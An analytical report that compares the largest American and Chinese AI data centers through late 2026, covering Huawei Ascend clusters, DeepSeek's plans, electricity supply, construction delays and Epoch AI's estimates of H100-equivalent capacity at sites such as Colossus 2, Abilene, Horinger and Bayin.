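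In November a 950DT cluster opened in the southern port of Shantou, next to the landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. It processes requests from foreign customers and sends back the results, a business that Chinese companies call exporting tokens. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) described it as the first cluster to use the chip, although it also mentioned the one in Shanghai, and gave its cost as 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Epoch AI thinks $20,000 is a reasonable guess at the price of a 950DT. At that price, the whole budget would have bought about 7,500 chips, or 3,800 H100e, but the real number must be lower because not all of the money went on chips.

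DeepSeek plans a larger cluster, with at least 160,000 950DTs, at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg story. That would be about 81,000 H100e, less than a third of a SuperCluster. Syzov (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, covered the same story and added that the installation would be larger than any publicly known cluster of Ascend chips and that Huawei might need more than a year to fill the order. One person familiar with Huawei's production thought China could have several clusters of that size by the time DeepSeek's opened. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* put the site at roughly 1 GW and its partial opening in late 2027 or early 2028.

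DeepSeek would use these chips for inference, which means answering users' requests. It has no current plan to train models on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, wants to train on Chinese chips. He told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

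Huawei's rivals also made large claims. At the July conference, the server maker Sugon exhibited its Dawning 8000, which China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, called China's first domestically produced AI supercluster of 100,000 chips. The exhibit was a wall of server racks, and the newspaper did not name a site where a full installation was running or give its computing power. Chinese chips vary too much in performance to estimate the system's H100e from the chip count alone.

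By early December 2026, with less than four weeks of the quarter left, there was no public report of an Atlas 950 SuperCluster in operation or of a customer for one. Huawei was very unlikely to have had enough chips to build one. Epoch AI estimates that a memory shortage would limit Huawei to about 320,000 950DT chips in all of 2026, or 61% of what one SuperCluster needs, and other customers wanted those chips too.

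At its annual conference in September, Huawei moved the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year for one version and the third quarter for another. The Ascend 960 supernode it presented had 4,096 chips and 8 exaFLOPS, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That is about a quarter of the size of the machine Xu had announced a year earlier, though each chip would be as fast as he had promised. Huawei may be adding the smaller supernode to its original plan rather than replacing the larger one. An Atlas 960 SuperCluster would take about 250 of the smaller supernodes, so building one would require Huawei to make more than three times as many 960s as Epoch AI thinks it made 950DTs in 2026.

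### Putting every chip in one place

China might have matched the largest American sites in 2026 by putting all the dies TSMC had made for Huawei into one system, without using any of Huawei's new chips.

One online estimate in 2025 worked through the possibility. It assumed that TSMC had made about 2.1 million dies for the Ascend 910C, fewer than the 3 million that Heim reported. Each 910C contains two, so Huawei could make nearly 1.1 million chips, with about the same computing power as 350,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. OpenAI's site at Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 GB200s in 2026. At 2.5 H100e each:

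All of Huawei's dies: 350,000 × 2.5 = 875,000 H100e

Abilene: 400,000 to 500,000 × 2.5 = 1 to 1.25 million H100e

A single Chinese system would therefore have had 70–88% of Abilene's planned capacity. It would have needed about 2.5 GW of power, because the 910C systems used 2.3 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. It would also have needed funding. The estimate applied only to late 2026, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, would begin to reach American sites around the start of 2027, and a stock of old dies could not grow to match it.

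The forecast of chip numbers was fairly accurate. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's production come to about 610,000 910Cs through 2025 and another 430,000 in 2026. The total of 1.04 million is equivalent to some 790,000 H100e, three times the capacity of the planned SuperCluster.

But Huawei did not pool them. By September 2025 it had installed more than 300 of its 384-chip supernodes for over 20 customers. By July 2026 the number had passed 750, in industries from banking to health care, and by September it was over 1,000. If each had the full 384 chips, 1,000 supernodes would hold 384,000, or about 292,000 H100e. So Chinese customers' Huawei supernodes probably had more computing power in total than a SuperCluster, but they were spread around the country.

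Huawei also has to divide its new Ascend 950 chips among DeepSeek and several other buyers. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about orders after DeepSeek released its V4 model, which runs on the chip, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). Huawei is trying to export small quantities too. The Chinese government would probably have to overrule all these buyers to concentrate the chips at one enormous site, as it does in the *AI 2027* scenario.

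Cost is another objection. In an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, some readers thought Huawei's 384-chip supernode had overturned the *AI 2027* forecast. A defender of the forecast replied that the supernode delivered about half as much computing per dollar as the systems available to American companies, which were also investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. Those figures imply that American companies could buy eight to ten times as much computing power. Pooling chips might make up for the difference at one site, but other Chinese companies would have to go without.

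China could also fill a giant site with imported chips, a prospect that depends on American policy and hardly at all on Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, warned that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 could enable it to build some of the largest AI data centers in the world. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the shipment would equal three million H100e, more than twice the forecast for Colossus 2.

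The Council on Foreign Relations thought it virtually impossible for Huawei to catch up by itself, and wrote that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. The hundredfold figure looks overstated. On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, Huawei would make 880,000 H100e and Nvidia 23 million, so a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output for that year. Still, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to grow far less than that by 2028.

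### Electricity and building speed

A longer-term argument is based on electricity. If power becomes the main limit on AI sites, the country that can supply it fastest should eventually build the largest ones. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of the world's electricity and 2.4 times as much as the United States. That year, it added more than three times France's total generating capacity. It plans to add another 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030, more than the European Union's total capacity, with two-thirds of the growth coming from renewable sources.

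American companies face long waits for grid connections. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States imports many of its transformers, some from China. Microsoft disclosed in 2025 that it had AI chips in storage for lack of power (Nolan 2025, *Is China about to win the AI race?*).

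Chinese companies also face less resistance from the public and regulators. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) contrasted the opposition to American technology companies with "smooth sailing" for Chinese ones. Nolan attributed China's speed partly to the government's active role in the economy, which brings subsidised electricity and simpler approvals.

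Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", citing export controls, Western cynicism and China's easier access to energy. He soon softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America". OpenAI has warned that the United States cannot keep its advantage in AI if the "electron gap" with China persists. Yew and Wen also report that Elon Musk predicted China will one day have far more computing power than all other countries, partly because of its electricity supply.

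All three have business reasons to give these warnings. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and OpenAI and Musk's companies want permission to build power plants and data centers faster. Their facts about electricity are still sound, and Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project also expect power to be less of a problem for China than for the US. But a country's electricity supply is a doubtful guide to the size of its largest cluster.

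Less efficient chips offset much of China's advantage in electricity. Huawei's Horinger site has about 2.1 kW of IT power for each H100e, compared with 0.86 kW at the first Colossus 2 cluster. The Chinese site therefore needs 2.4 times as much electricity for the same peak computing power, and China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States. If both countries devoted the same share of their electricity to AI and used hardware like this, they would have about the same amount of computing power. To pull ahead, China would have to devote a larger share, keep widening its lead in generation or make more efficient chips.

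China could devote a larger share of its electricity to AI. With cooling and other overheads, an Atlas 950 SuperCluster would need about 1.3 GW. The five-year plan adds an average of 300 GW of capacity a year, so one SuperCluster would take less than half a percent of a year's addition, although wind and solar plants often run well below capacity. A lack of power is therefore unlikely to have kept Huawei from building the cluster in 2026.

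There is less evidence on building speed, and Huawei's campus at Horinger does not support the idea that Chinese AI sites open unusually fast. Workers began clearing land there in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. On average, the buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. The site reached 170 MW of IT power in August 2026, after 34 months. In 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of 12 to 43 months for American sites to reach 1 GW of facility power.

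One Horinger building was nearly complete in February 2025, though it lacked several of its cooling towers, and it did not start running until May 2026. Huawei may have built the shell quickly and then waited for chips, so construction may not have caused the delay. This is only one campus, but it suggests that fast approvals and plentiful electricity are not enough to open a large AI site quickly.

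Musk and OpenAI gave no dates, so events in 2026 could not prove them wrong. The defender of *AI 2027* who dismissed Huawei's supernode thought China had "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030. By then China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique that is used to make the most advanced chips and that export controls now keep out of its reach. American companies would also face power shortages that Chinese companies would not.

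## How large the American sites became

The largest American AI site grew from about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1,475,000 in late November 2026. Despite this growth, most of the leading sites opened later than expected. Epoch AI had named five sites it expected to pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026, and all five were late.

### From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2

In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis overtook a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had about 80,000 H100e, as the largest site. xAI had started converting a former Electrolux factory only that April. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 139 MW of IT power and a cost of $5.3 billion in September, and about double both figures by February 2025, when the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Amazon overtook it in June 2025 with a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New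 Carlisle* lists nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in the first seven buildings, each worth about 0.6 H100e.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta, was the largest for two months in late 2025. New Carlisle then held the record until Colossus 2 roughly quadrupled in size between March and June 2026.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
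| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 398 MW |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | 321 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

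Epoch AI expects its dates for record-setting sites to be right to within three months about 80% of the time. The table leaves out Fairwater Atlanta's second stage of 769,000 H100e because Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates it only one day before Colossus 2 passed a million H100e.

Estimates that Epoch AI published in June 2026 showed Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, becoming the largest site in February and again in May. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimates for those months. Its *Meta Prometheus* now lists 419,000 H100 equivalents from January until the end of August, so on current figures Prometheus was never the largest. Some of its buildings looked finished from above, but the power plant they needed was not ready.

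The June analysis fitted a trend to ten record-setting stages and found that the record was growing 3.3 times a year, or doubling every seven months. To test how much errors in the data mattered, Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates 1,000 times and fitted the trend again. Nine-tenths of the results were between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The central figure survives both the revision to Prometheus and the later growth of Colossus 2:

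1,475,000 ÷ 100,000 = 14.75 times in about 2.23 years

14.75^(1 ÷ 2.23) ≈ 3.3 times a year

The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Newer chips account for the difference. Colossus 1 needed 1.39 kW of IT power per H100e in 2024, and Colossus 2 needed 0.84 kW in late 2026.

### The ranking in late November 2026

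Epoch AI listed these as the five largest sites in the world by computing capacity, all of them American:

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100e | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about $47 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39 billion |
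| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | $24 billion |

The cost for Colossus 2 is Epoch AI's earlier rate for the site, about $38 million per megawatt, multiplied by its new size. New Carlisle would rank second by power, because its Trainium2 chips need about 1.27 kW per H100e, about 50% more than the chips in Memphis.

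Colossus 2's lead is much more secure than the order of the other four. The figure for Prometheus is based on the assumption that two gas plants were fully running by 30 November, as planning documents had suggested. The last stage that Epoch AI confirmed from images, at the end of August, was 536,000 H100e. Abilene's figure includes two buildings that nobody has confirmed are open. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, those six amount to 764,000 H100e, which would put Abilene just behind Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI dates the last two buildings to 1 November because the eighth building looked in March much as the third had seven months before it opened.

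### Colossus 2, stage by stage

xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis in March 2025, by which time workers were already clearing land beside it. The company merged into SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX's S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, disclosed the number of processors in each of the first three stages. Epoch AI worked out when each stage opened by comparing those disclosures with satellite images of the cooling equipment and turbines.

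| Date | Processors added | Total H100e | IT power | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Late November 2026 | not disclosed | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about $47 billion |
| First quarter of 2027 (plan) | not disclosed | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

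The June stage is less certain than the first two because the S-1 described it as the next phase of expansion. Epoch AI inferred that it was finished by the middle of June from the site's cooling, which could support about 850 MW of IT power, and its generating capacity, which could support about 900 MW. Both figures are somewhat below the 946 MW Epoch AI lists, but well within the usual error of its cooling estimates. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories* reports that the S-1 gave about 1.0 GW of "compute power" for both Colossus sites together. Subtracting the little over 300 MW at Colossus 1 leaves roughly 700 MW for Colossus 2. That is more than the 430 MW of its first two clusters but less than the 830 MW it would have with the whole expansion, so the expansion was probably partly complete when SpaceX wrote the filing.

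Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* describes an earlier draft of the S-1 that put the site's first two clusters at a much lower cost, $2.7 million per megawatt, or about a quarter of the industry benchmark. At that price, 430 MW would cost about $1.2 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $18.6 billion. The draft figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, since Epoch AI puts the typical cost of computing hardware alone at $30 million per megawatt of server power. It puts everything else, including the building, cooling and electrical equipment, at $14 million per megawatt, though SpaceX may well have built the shell and power supply for less.

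xAI saved time mainly by generating electricity on or near the site instead of waiting for grid power. The practice was already controversial at Colossus 1, where the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 gas turbines from the air in May 2025, although xAI had permission for only 15. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, the company bought a former Duke Energy power plant in July in Southaven, Mississippi, six miles from Colossus 2 and just across the state line. Mississippi regulators let xAI run turbines there for a year without a permit, and by September seven were operating, with a capacity of about 245 MW.

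SpaceX planned to spend another $2.8 billion on turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile ones, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. By then the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued over nearly 30 turbines that lacked permits, and the Environmental Protection Agency had found that xAI was breaking federal law. SpaceX warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business.

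On 29 November 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority's 500-kilovolt network, which would provide almost a gigawatt of additional power (Faisal 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). SpaceX is also installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, enough to run the site at its November capacity for a little over three hours.

### The five gigawatt dates

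Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast was for facility power. To compare the sites with it, Amazon's IT power must be multiplied by 1.2, and the IT power of Colossus 2 and Abilene by 1.4. Either factor could apply to Fairwater Atlanta, which outside companies built, and to Prometheus, which they built in part, but both sites stay below 1 GW even with the larger factor.

| Site | Forecast date | Date it passed 1 GW | IT power | Facility power |
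|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 910 MW | 1,090 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,320 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | not by late November | 636 MW | 760–890 MW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | not by late November | 676 MW | 810–950 MW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,150 MW |

New Carlisle's two-month delay is too short to mean much, given the uncertainty in the dates. Its opening date is also unusually hard to check because the buildings have no external cooling equipment, and Epoch AI estimated it mainly from their roofs and backup generators.

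Colossus 2 reached 1 GW four months later than Epoch AI had forecast, and even longer after Musk said it had. In January 2026 Musk announced that it was already a gigawatt site. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported Epoch AI's response that the site had about 350 MW of cooling. That was too little to run the advertised 550,000 processors at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI then expected the site to reach 1 GW by May, and its records show the site passing that level in mid-June.

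Colossus 2 was still the fastest of the five sites. It passed 1 GW less than 16 months after workers began clearing land, though xAI had projected 12 months. New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene about 29. Colossus 2 also reached the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI had forecast for 2026, about a month before the end of the year.

At Fairwater Atlanta, by contrast, lateness explains only part of the miss. The site's last two buildings opened in June, and Epoch AI projects no further growth there. Epoch AI had called the site borderline in its original forecast, and the finished site was too small. Builders are putting up two more shells on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them.

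Prometheus will probably pass 1 GW in 2027. On the current schedule, it would do so in January (8 months late) if the factor is 1.4, or in July (14 months late) if it is 1.2.

### Finished buildings without power

The American delays came mostly after the buildings had roofs. By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days after a roof is finished to install racks, fit out the interior, connect the network and get the data center working. Several of the leading sites took much longer. Abilene's fourth building had a complete roof in September 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it opened in late May 2026, about eight months later. From outside, it had looked finished since March. On 22 April, Oracle said that 200 MW was operating at Abilene, which meant that only the first two buildings were in use.

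Fairwater Atlanta's fourth building took about as long. It had its roof and apparently all its mechanical equipment by February 2026, but in May equipment was still lying around the perimeter. Epoch AI took this as a sign of commissioning, the testing of power and cooling systems before full use.

Electricity was the clearest cause at Prometheus. Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents, which are quick to build, and planned to power them from gas plants next door. Five tents beside one plant looked structurally complete in May 2026. On 31 August, infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents in that group, and 138.8 MW of the plant's 200 MW of turbines running. The two observations agree well, at 67% of the tents and 69% of the turbine capacity. Another 12 tents to the north looked complete but were not yet running, because each group of six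 needed its own power plant. Epoch AI does not expect the last six to operate until July 2028.

Hyperion, Meta's site in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, may wait even longer for power. Satellite images from September 2026 showed three complete buildings with their cooling nearly installed. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* has moved its estimated opening date from January 2028 to the end of that year, when the local utility expects to finish two gas plants with a combined 1,508 MW. If that is right, the first two buildings will have had finished roofs for more than two and a half years before they open. Some buildings could open sooner if Meta finds another source of power.

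On-site generation does not always save time. xAI had turbines running at an existing power plant within two months of buying it, while Meta has had to wait for new plants to be built. Neither Abilene nor Fairwater Atlanta shows the same clear shortage of electricity. Abilene's gigawatt substation looked nearly finished in January, months before most of the buildings were ready to use it.

### What became of Stargate

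OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank intended to spend $500 billion on Stargate by 2029 and to build about 10 GW. By late 2025 they had chosen sites for nearly 7 GW, at a cost of more than $400 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at all seven American sites in April and put their total planned facility power at over 9 GW. Only Abilene was operating, with about 0.6 GW.

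In April, Epoch AI expected all eight buildings at Abilene to be ready in the third quarter of 2026, but it now expects the last two in November. More significantly, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW, which would have made Abilene a candidate for the largest site in the world. OpenAI decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project.

The other sites are at a much earlier stage. OpenAI had said that two of them, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. Epoch AI expects Milam County to be complete only in the fourth quarter of 2028, along with the remaining four sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. It gives no date for Lordstown, where it saw cleared land but no large data center under construction. The local authorities there have banned future data centers. At least three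 of the seven sites will use on-site gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which probably saves time but raises the cost.

Epoch AI noted that the whole programme could still finish by 2029. To do so, six sites would have to go from no operating capacity in April 2026 to about 8 GW in under three years. Epoch AI considered financing, equipment and local opposition serious obstacles.

### Plans for 2027 and 2028

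All the figures below are plans or projections. The dates are for the final stage that Epoch AI tracks at each site, except at Hyperion, which is due to grow to 5.2 million H100e by the end of 2029.

| Site | Planned date | Planned H100e | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | first quarter of 2027 | 1.8 million | 1,531 MW |
| New Carlisle | first quarter of 2028 | 1.7 million | 1,925 MW |
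| Fairwater Wisconsin | second quarter of 2028 | no current figure | 2,263 MW |
| Prometheus | third quarter of 2028 | 1.2 million | 1,022 MW |
| Stargate New Mexico | fourth quarter of 2028 | 4.6 million | 1,750 MW |
| Stargate Shackelford County, Texas | fourth quarter of 2028 | 4.2 million | 1,400 MW |
| Hyperion | end of 2028 | 2.8 million | 1,117 MW |

The figures for planned computing capacity, measured in H100e, are less reliable than those for planned power because they depend on assumptions about future chips. For the two Stargate sites, Epoch AI assumed that chips would keep improving at their past rate, so that each H100e would need less than half the IT power it needs at Colossus 2 today. Dates have also moved, and Epoch AI now projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned by power, will be fully running in the second quarter of 2028 rather than in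 September 2027, as previously expected.

These plans fall short of the growth trend in 2027. If the record kept growing 3.3 times a year, it would reach about 5.5 million H100e at the start of 2028. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would open and return the record to the trend. It has since moved its forecast for Hyperion back by a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* also records a cut in the projection for Cedar Rapids, which Meta may use, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million. Even if Cedar Rapids opened on the original schedule, it would have less than half the capacity the trend implies.

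SpaceX could fill the gap. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the company had 3.6 GW under construction across several sites and had raised its 2027 target from 10 GW to about 13 GW. It forecast that Colossus 2 alone would add nearly 2 GW in just under a year, with one new building taking about five months and another about four. If that figure refers to facility power, the addition would provide roughly 1.7 million H100e with the chips the site uses now and bring the site's total above three million.

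Knuhtsen and colleagues consider the 13 GW target possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW of it. By their count, however, SpaceX has less generating capacity than those sites would need. SemiAnalysis has been too optimistic about this company before. In September 2025 it thought Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt within about three months, Bisnow reported, but the site took nine months.

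## How large the Chinese sites became

In late November 2026, the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's records had about 123,000 H100e, only slightly more than Colossus 1 had in September 2024. That figure depends on a guess about which chips the site uses. News reports have described Chinese sites of one or two gigawatts, but those figures are for planned capacity or buildings that may still be mostly empty.

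### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The best evidence is for Huawei's campus at Horinger, which has about 81,000 H100e. Builders demolished several villages to make room for data centers in the district. Epoch AI estimates the opening date and size of each building separately:

| Building | Zone | Opened | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
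| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

Turning cooling fans are the main evidence that a building is running. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so only a moving fan leaves coloured ghosts in the image. Images of Building 1 showed these ghosts in June 2025, and what looked like water vapour over its cooling towers in March 2026.

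Epoch AI took longer to count Building 4 as fully running. In March 2026 the building had all its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and there was no vapour. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

Building 5 provides almost half of the site's operating capacity, but the only evidence that it is operating is that its fans were moving on 18 August. Fans also turn while engineers test a cooling system, so the building may not have been full of working servers then, though it probably is now.

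Building 2 looked complete in June, apart from some construction equipment around it, but had shown no sign of operation by August. The local government then announced that the building had passed a "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September, a step towards opening. Epoch AI inferred that the structure was finished but the servers were not in place, and allowed three months to install them, which gives an opening date of 22 December. If that is right, Horinger will end the year with 104,000 H100e.

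None of these signs shows what is in the racks. Cottier and Bye used the 76% occupancy rate of the whole Horinger district, but Huawei's campus could be fuller or emptier. According to Huawei's documents, however, the campus has "hypernode" servers, which are mainly for training and running large models. The estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs at Horinger is also plausible for the company's flagship site, since it would be 11–12% of the roughly 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye's 90% interval is still very wide, at 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

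The figure of 81,000 H100e probably overstates the site's training capacity. The Ascend 910C reaches its rated 8-bit speed only with whole numbers. It has no built-in support for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek uses in training, as Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek has converted finished models to whole numbers to run them on the chip. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 processor does as much training as eight to ten 910Cs, although its H100e rating is only 3.3 times as high.

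The next building, Building 6, will use Ascend 950 chips and raise the site's IT power by 63%, from 216 MW to 351 MW, but its rated computing capacity in H100e by only 36%. Epoch AI counts an Ascend 950DT as about half an H100, and the older 910C as 0.76. But the newer chip supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the improvement for training should be larger than the H100e figures suggest. According to an unconfirmed report, Huawei could eventually expand the campus to 50 buildings.

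### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

VNET, which rents out data center space, owns the Bayin campus in the city of Ulanqab. According to Epoch AI, its first building opened in July 2025 with 21,000 H100e. Three more had opened by December, bringing the site to 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, one and a half times as many as Horinger has now.

The evidence that these buildings are running is weaker than at Horinger. Epoch AI did not see moving fans or vapour. It estimated when each building opened by taking the date the structure was complete and adding three months for installing equipment. Several American buildings took about eight months to open after they had a roof, so the Chinese dates could easily be too early. But the last of the four was complete in September 2025, so it would have been running by May 2026 even if it also took eight months. All four are probably open by now, unless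 they lack chips or power.

It is not clear who uses the chips. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as their possible user and owner, but marks both as speculative. VNET has said the campus is meant for large language models and handles requests related to training. The city's data bureau lists ByteDance among the companies with model-training projects in Ulanqab, according to Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026). This fits Epoch AI's guess, but many companies rent space in the city, and ByteDance could be in a different building.

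Epoch AI assumes that the campus uses Ascend 910Cs, which would mean a surprisingly large number of them:

123,000 H100e ÷ 0.76 ≈ 162,000 chips

That is more than a quarter of the roughly 610,000 that Huawei made through the end of 2025. It is also more than the 115,000 chips in the 300 supernodes Huawei had installed for all its customers by September 2025, although Huawei sells 910Cs in smaller servers too. ByteDance reportedly approached Huawei after DeepSeek released V4, months after these buildings were supposed to have opened, though it could have bought Huawei chips earlier. Still, if ByteDance is the user, there is a good chance that at least some of the chips are of another kind.

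Computing per megawatt is another reason for caution. In Epoch AI's figures, Bayin has 17% more H100e per megawatt than Horinger, although nearly all of Horinger's chips are the same type as Bayin's. At Horinger's rate, Bayin would have about 105,000 H100e. It would then be uncertain which site is larger, even if Bayin does use 910Cs.

Bayin could also be larger than the records show, because the latest satellite image dates from 6 May 2026. By then one more building had all its chillers and needed only a roof, and Epoch AI thought it would be running by the end of the year. The five unopened buildings in the campus's nine-building section should add an average of 53,000 H100e each, so opening one would bring the site to about 176,000. Epoch AI projects that the whole section will have 388,000 H100e and 700 MW by September 2027. VNET plans three clusters of a gigawatt or more by 2036.

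### What a different chip would mean

Estimates of a site's size depend heavily on which chip it is assumed to use. In June 2026, Epoch AI put Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, at about 130,000 H100e, which would have made it the largest in China. By mid-July, after changing its assumption about the chip, it had cut the estimate to 32,000.

Satellite images show that in September 2025 a large substation was connected to the power lines and three buildings had all their chillers. Three more buildings had theirs by December, but snow lay in some of the fan openings. Running chillers blow out warm air that would have melted the snow, so Epoch AI concluded that those units were off. It assumes that all six buildings were ready by January 2026, with 169 MW of IT power in total.

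The current estimate assumes Nvidia's H20, which uses 400 watts to an H100's 700 but has only 15% of its peak speed, so a building full of H20s needs a lot of power and cooling for little computing. If Epoch AI's earlier power estimate was about the same as the current one, the June estimate implied 0.77 H100e per kilowatt. Colossus 1, which used H100s and H200s, had 0.72. The June estimate therefore apparently assumed Alibaba had chips about as efficient as those that American export controls were meant to keep out of China.

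The same change would have a large effect on Bayin. Applying each rate to its 221 MW gives:

| Chips at Bayin | H100e per kilowatt | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20, at Zhangbei's current rate | 0.19 | 42,000 |
| Ascend 910C, as Epoch AI assumes | 0.56 | 123,000 |
| Chips as efficient as in the June estimate for Zhangbei | 0.77 | 170,000 |

With H20s, Bayin would have about half as much computing capacity as Horinger. The largest Chinese site would then be Horinger or Huawei's campus at Wuhu, and Colossus 2 would have up to 18 times the capacity of the largest Chinese site instead of 12. A mixture of chips would give a figure in between. Satellite images can't show which chips Bayin has, because the cooling equipment looks the same for all of them.

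The estimate for Horinger is more certain in this respect. Huawei owns the chips there and has strong reason to use its own designs, so the main doubts are about how full the racks are and how many chips each holds.

### Huawei's campus at Wuhu

Apart from Bayin, Wuhu is the only site that Cottier and Bye thought likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That suggests roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100e for Wuhu, although they gave no figure for it in that comparison.

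Wuhu is a city in Anhui province, west of Shanghai. Moomoo, a financial news and trading service, reported the opening of Huawei's cloud data center there in June 2024. It was the last of the main hubs in Huawei's national network, and Eric Xu presented it as a place where companies could rent computing power instead of building their own. A supernode followed in April 2025, according to Gizmochina (2025). One 384-chip supernode provides only about 290 H100e, so if Wuhu now rivals Horinger, most of its capacity must have been added since then.

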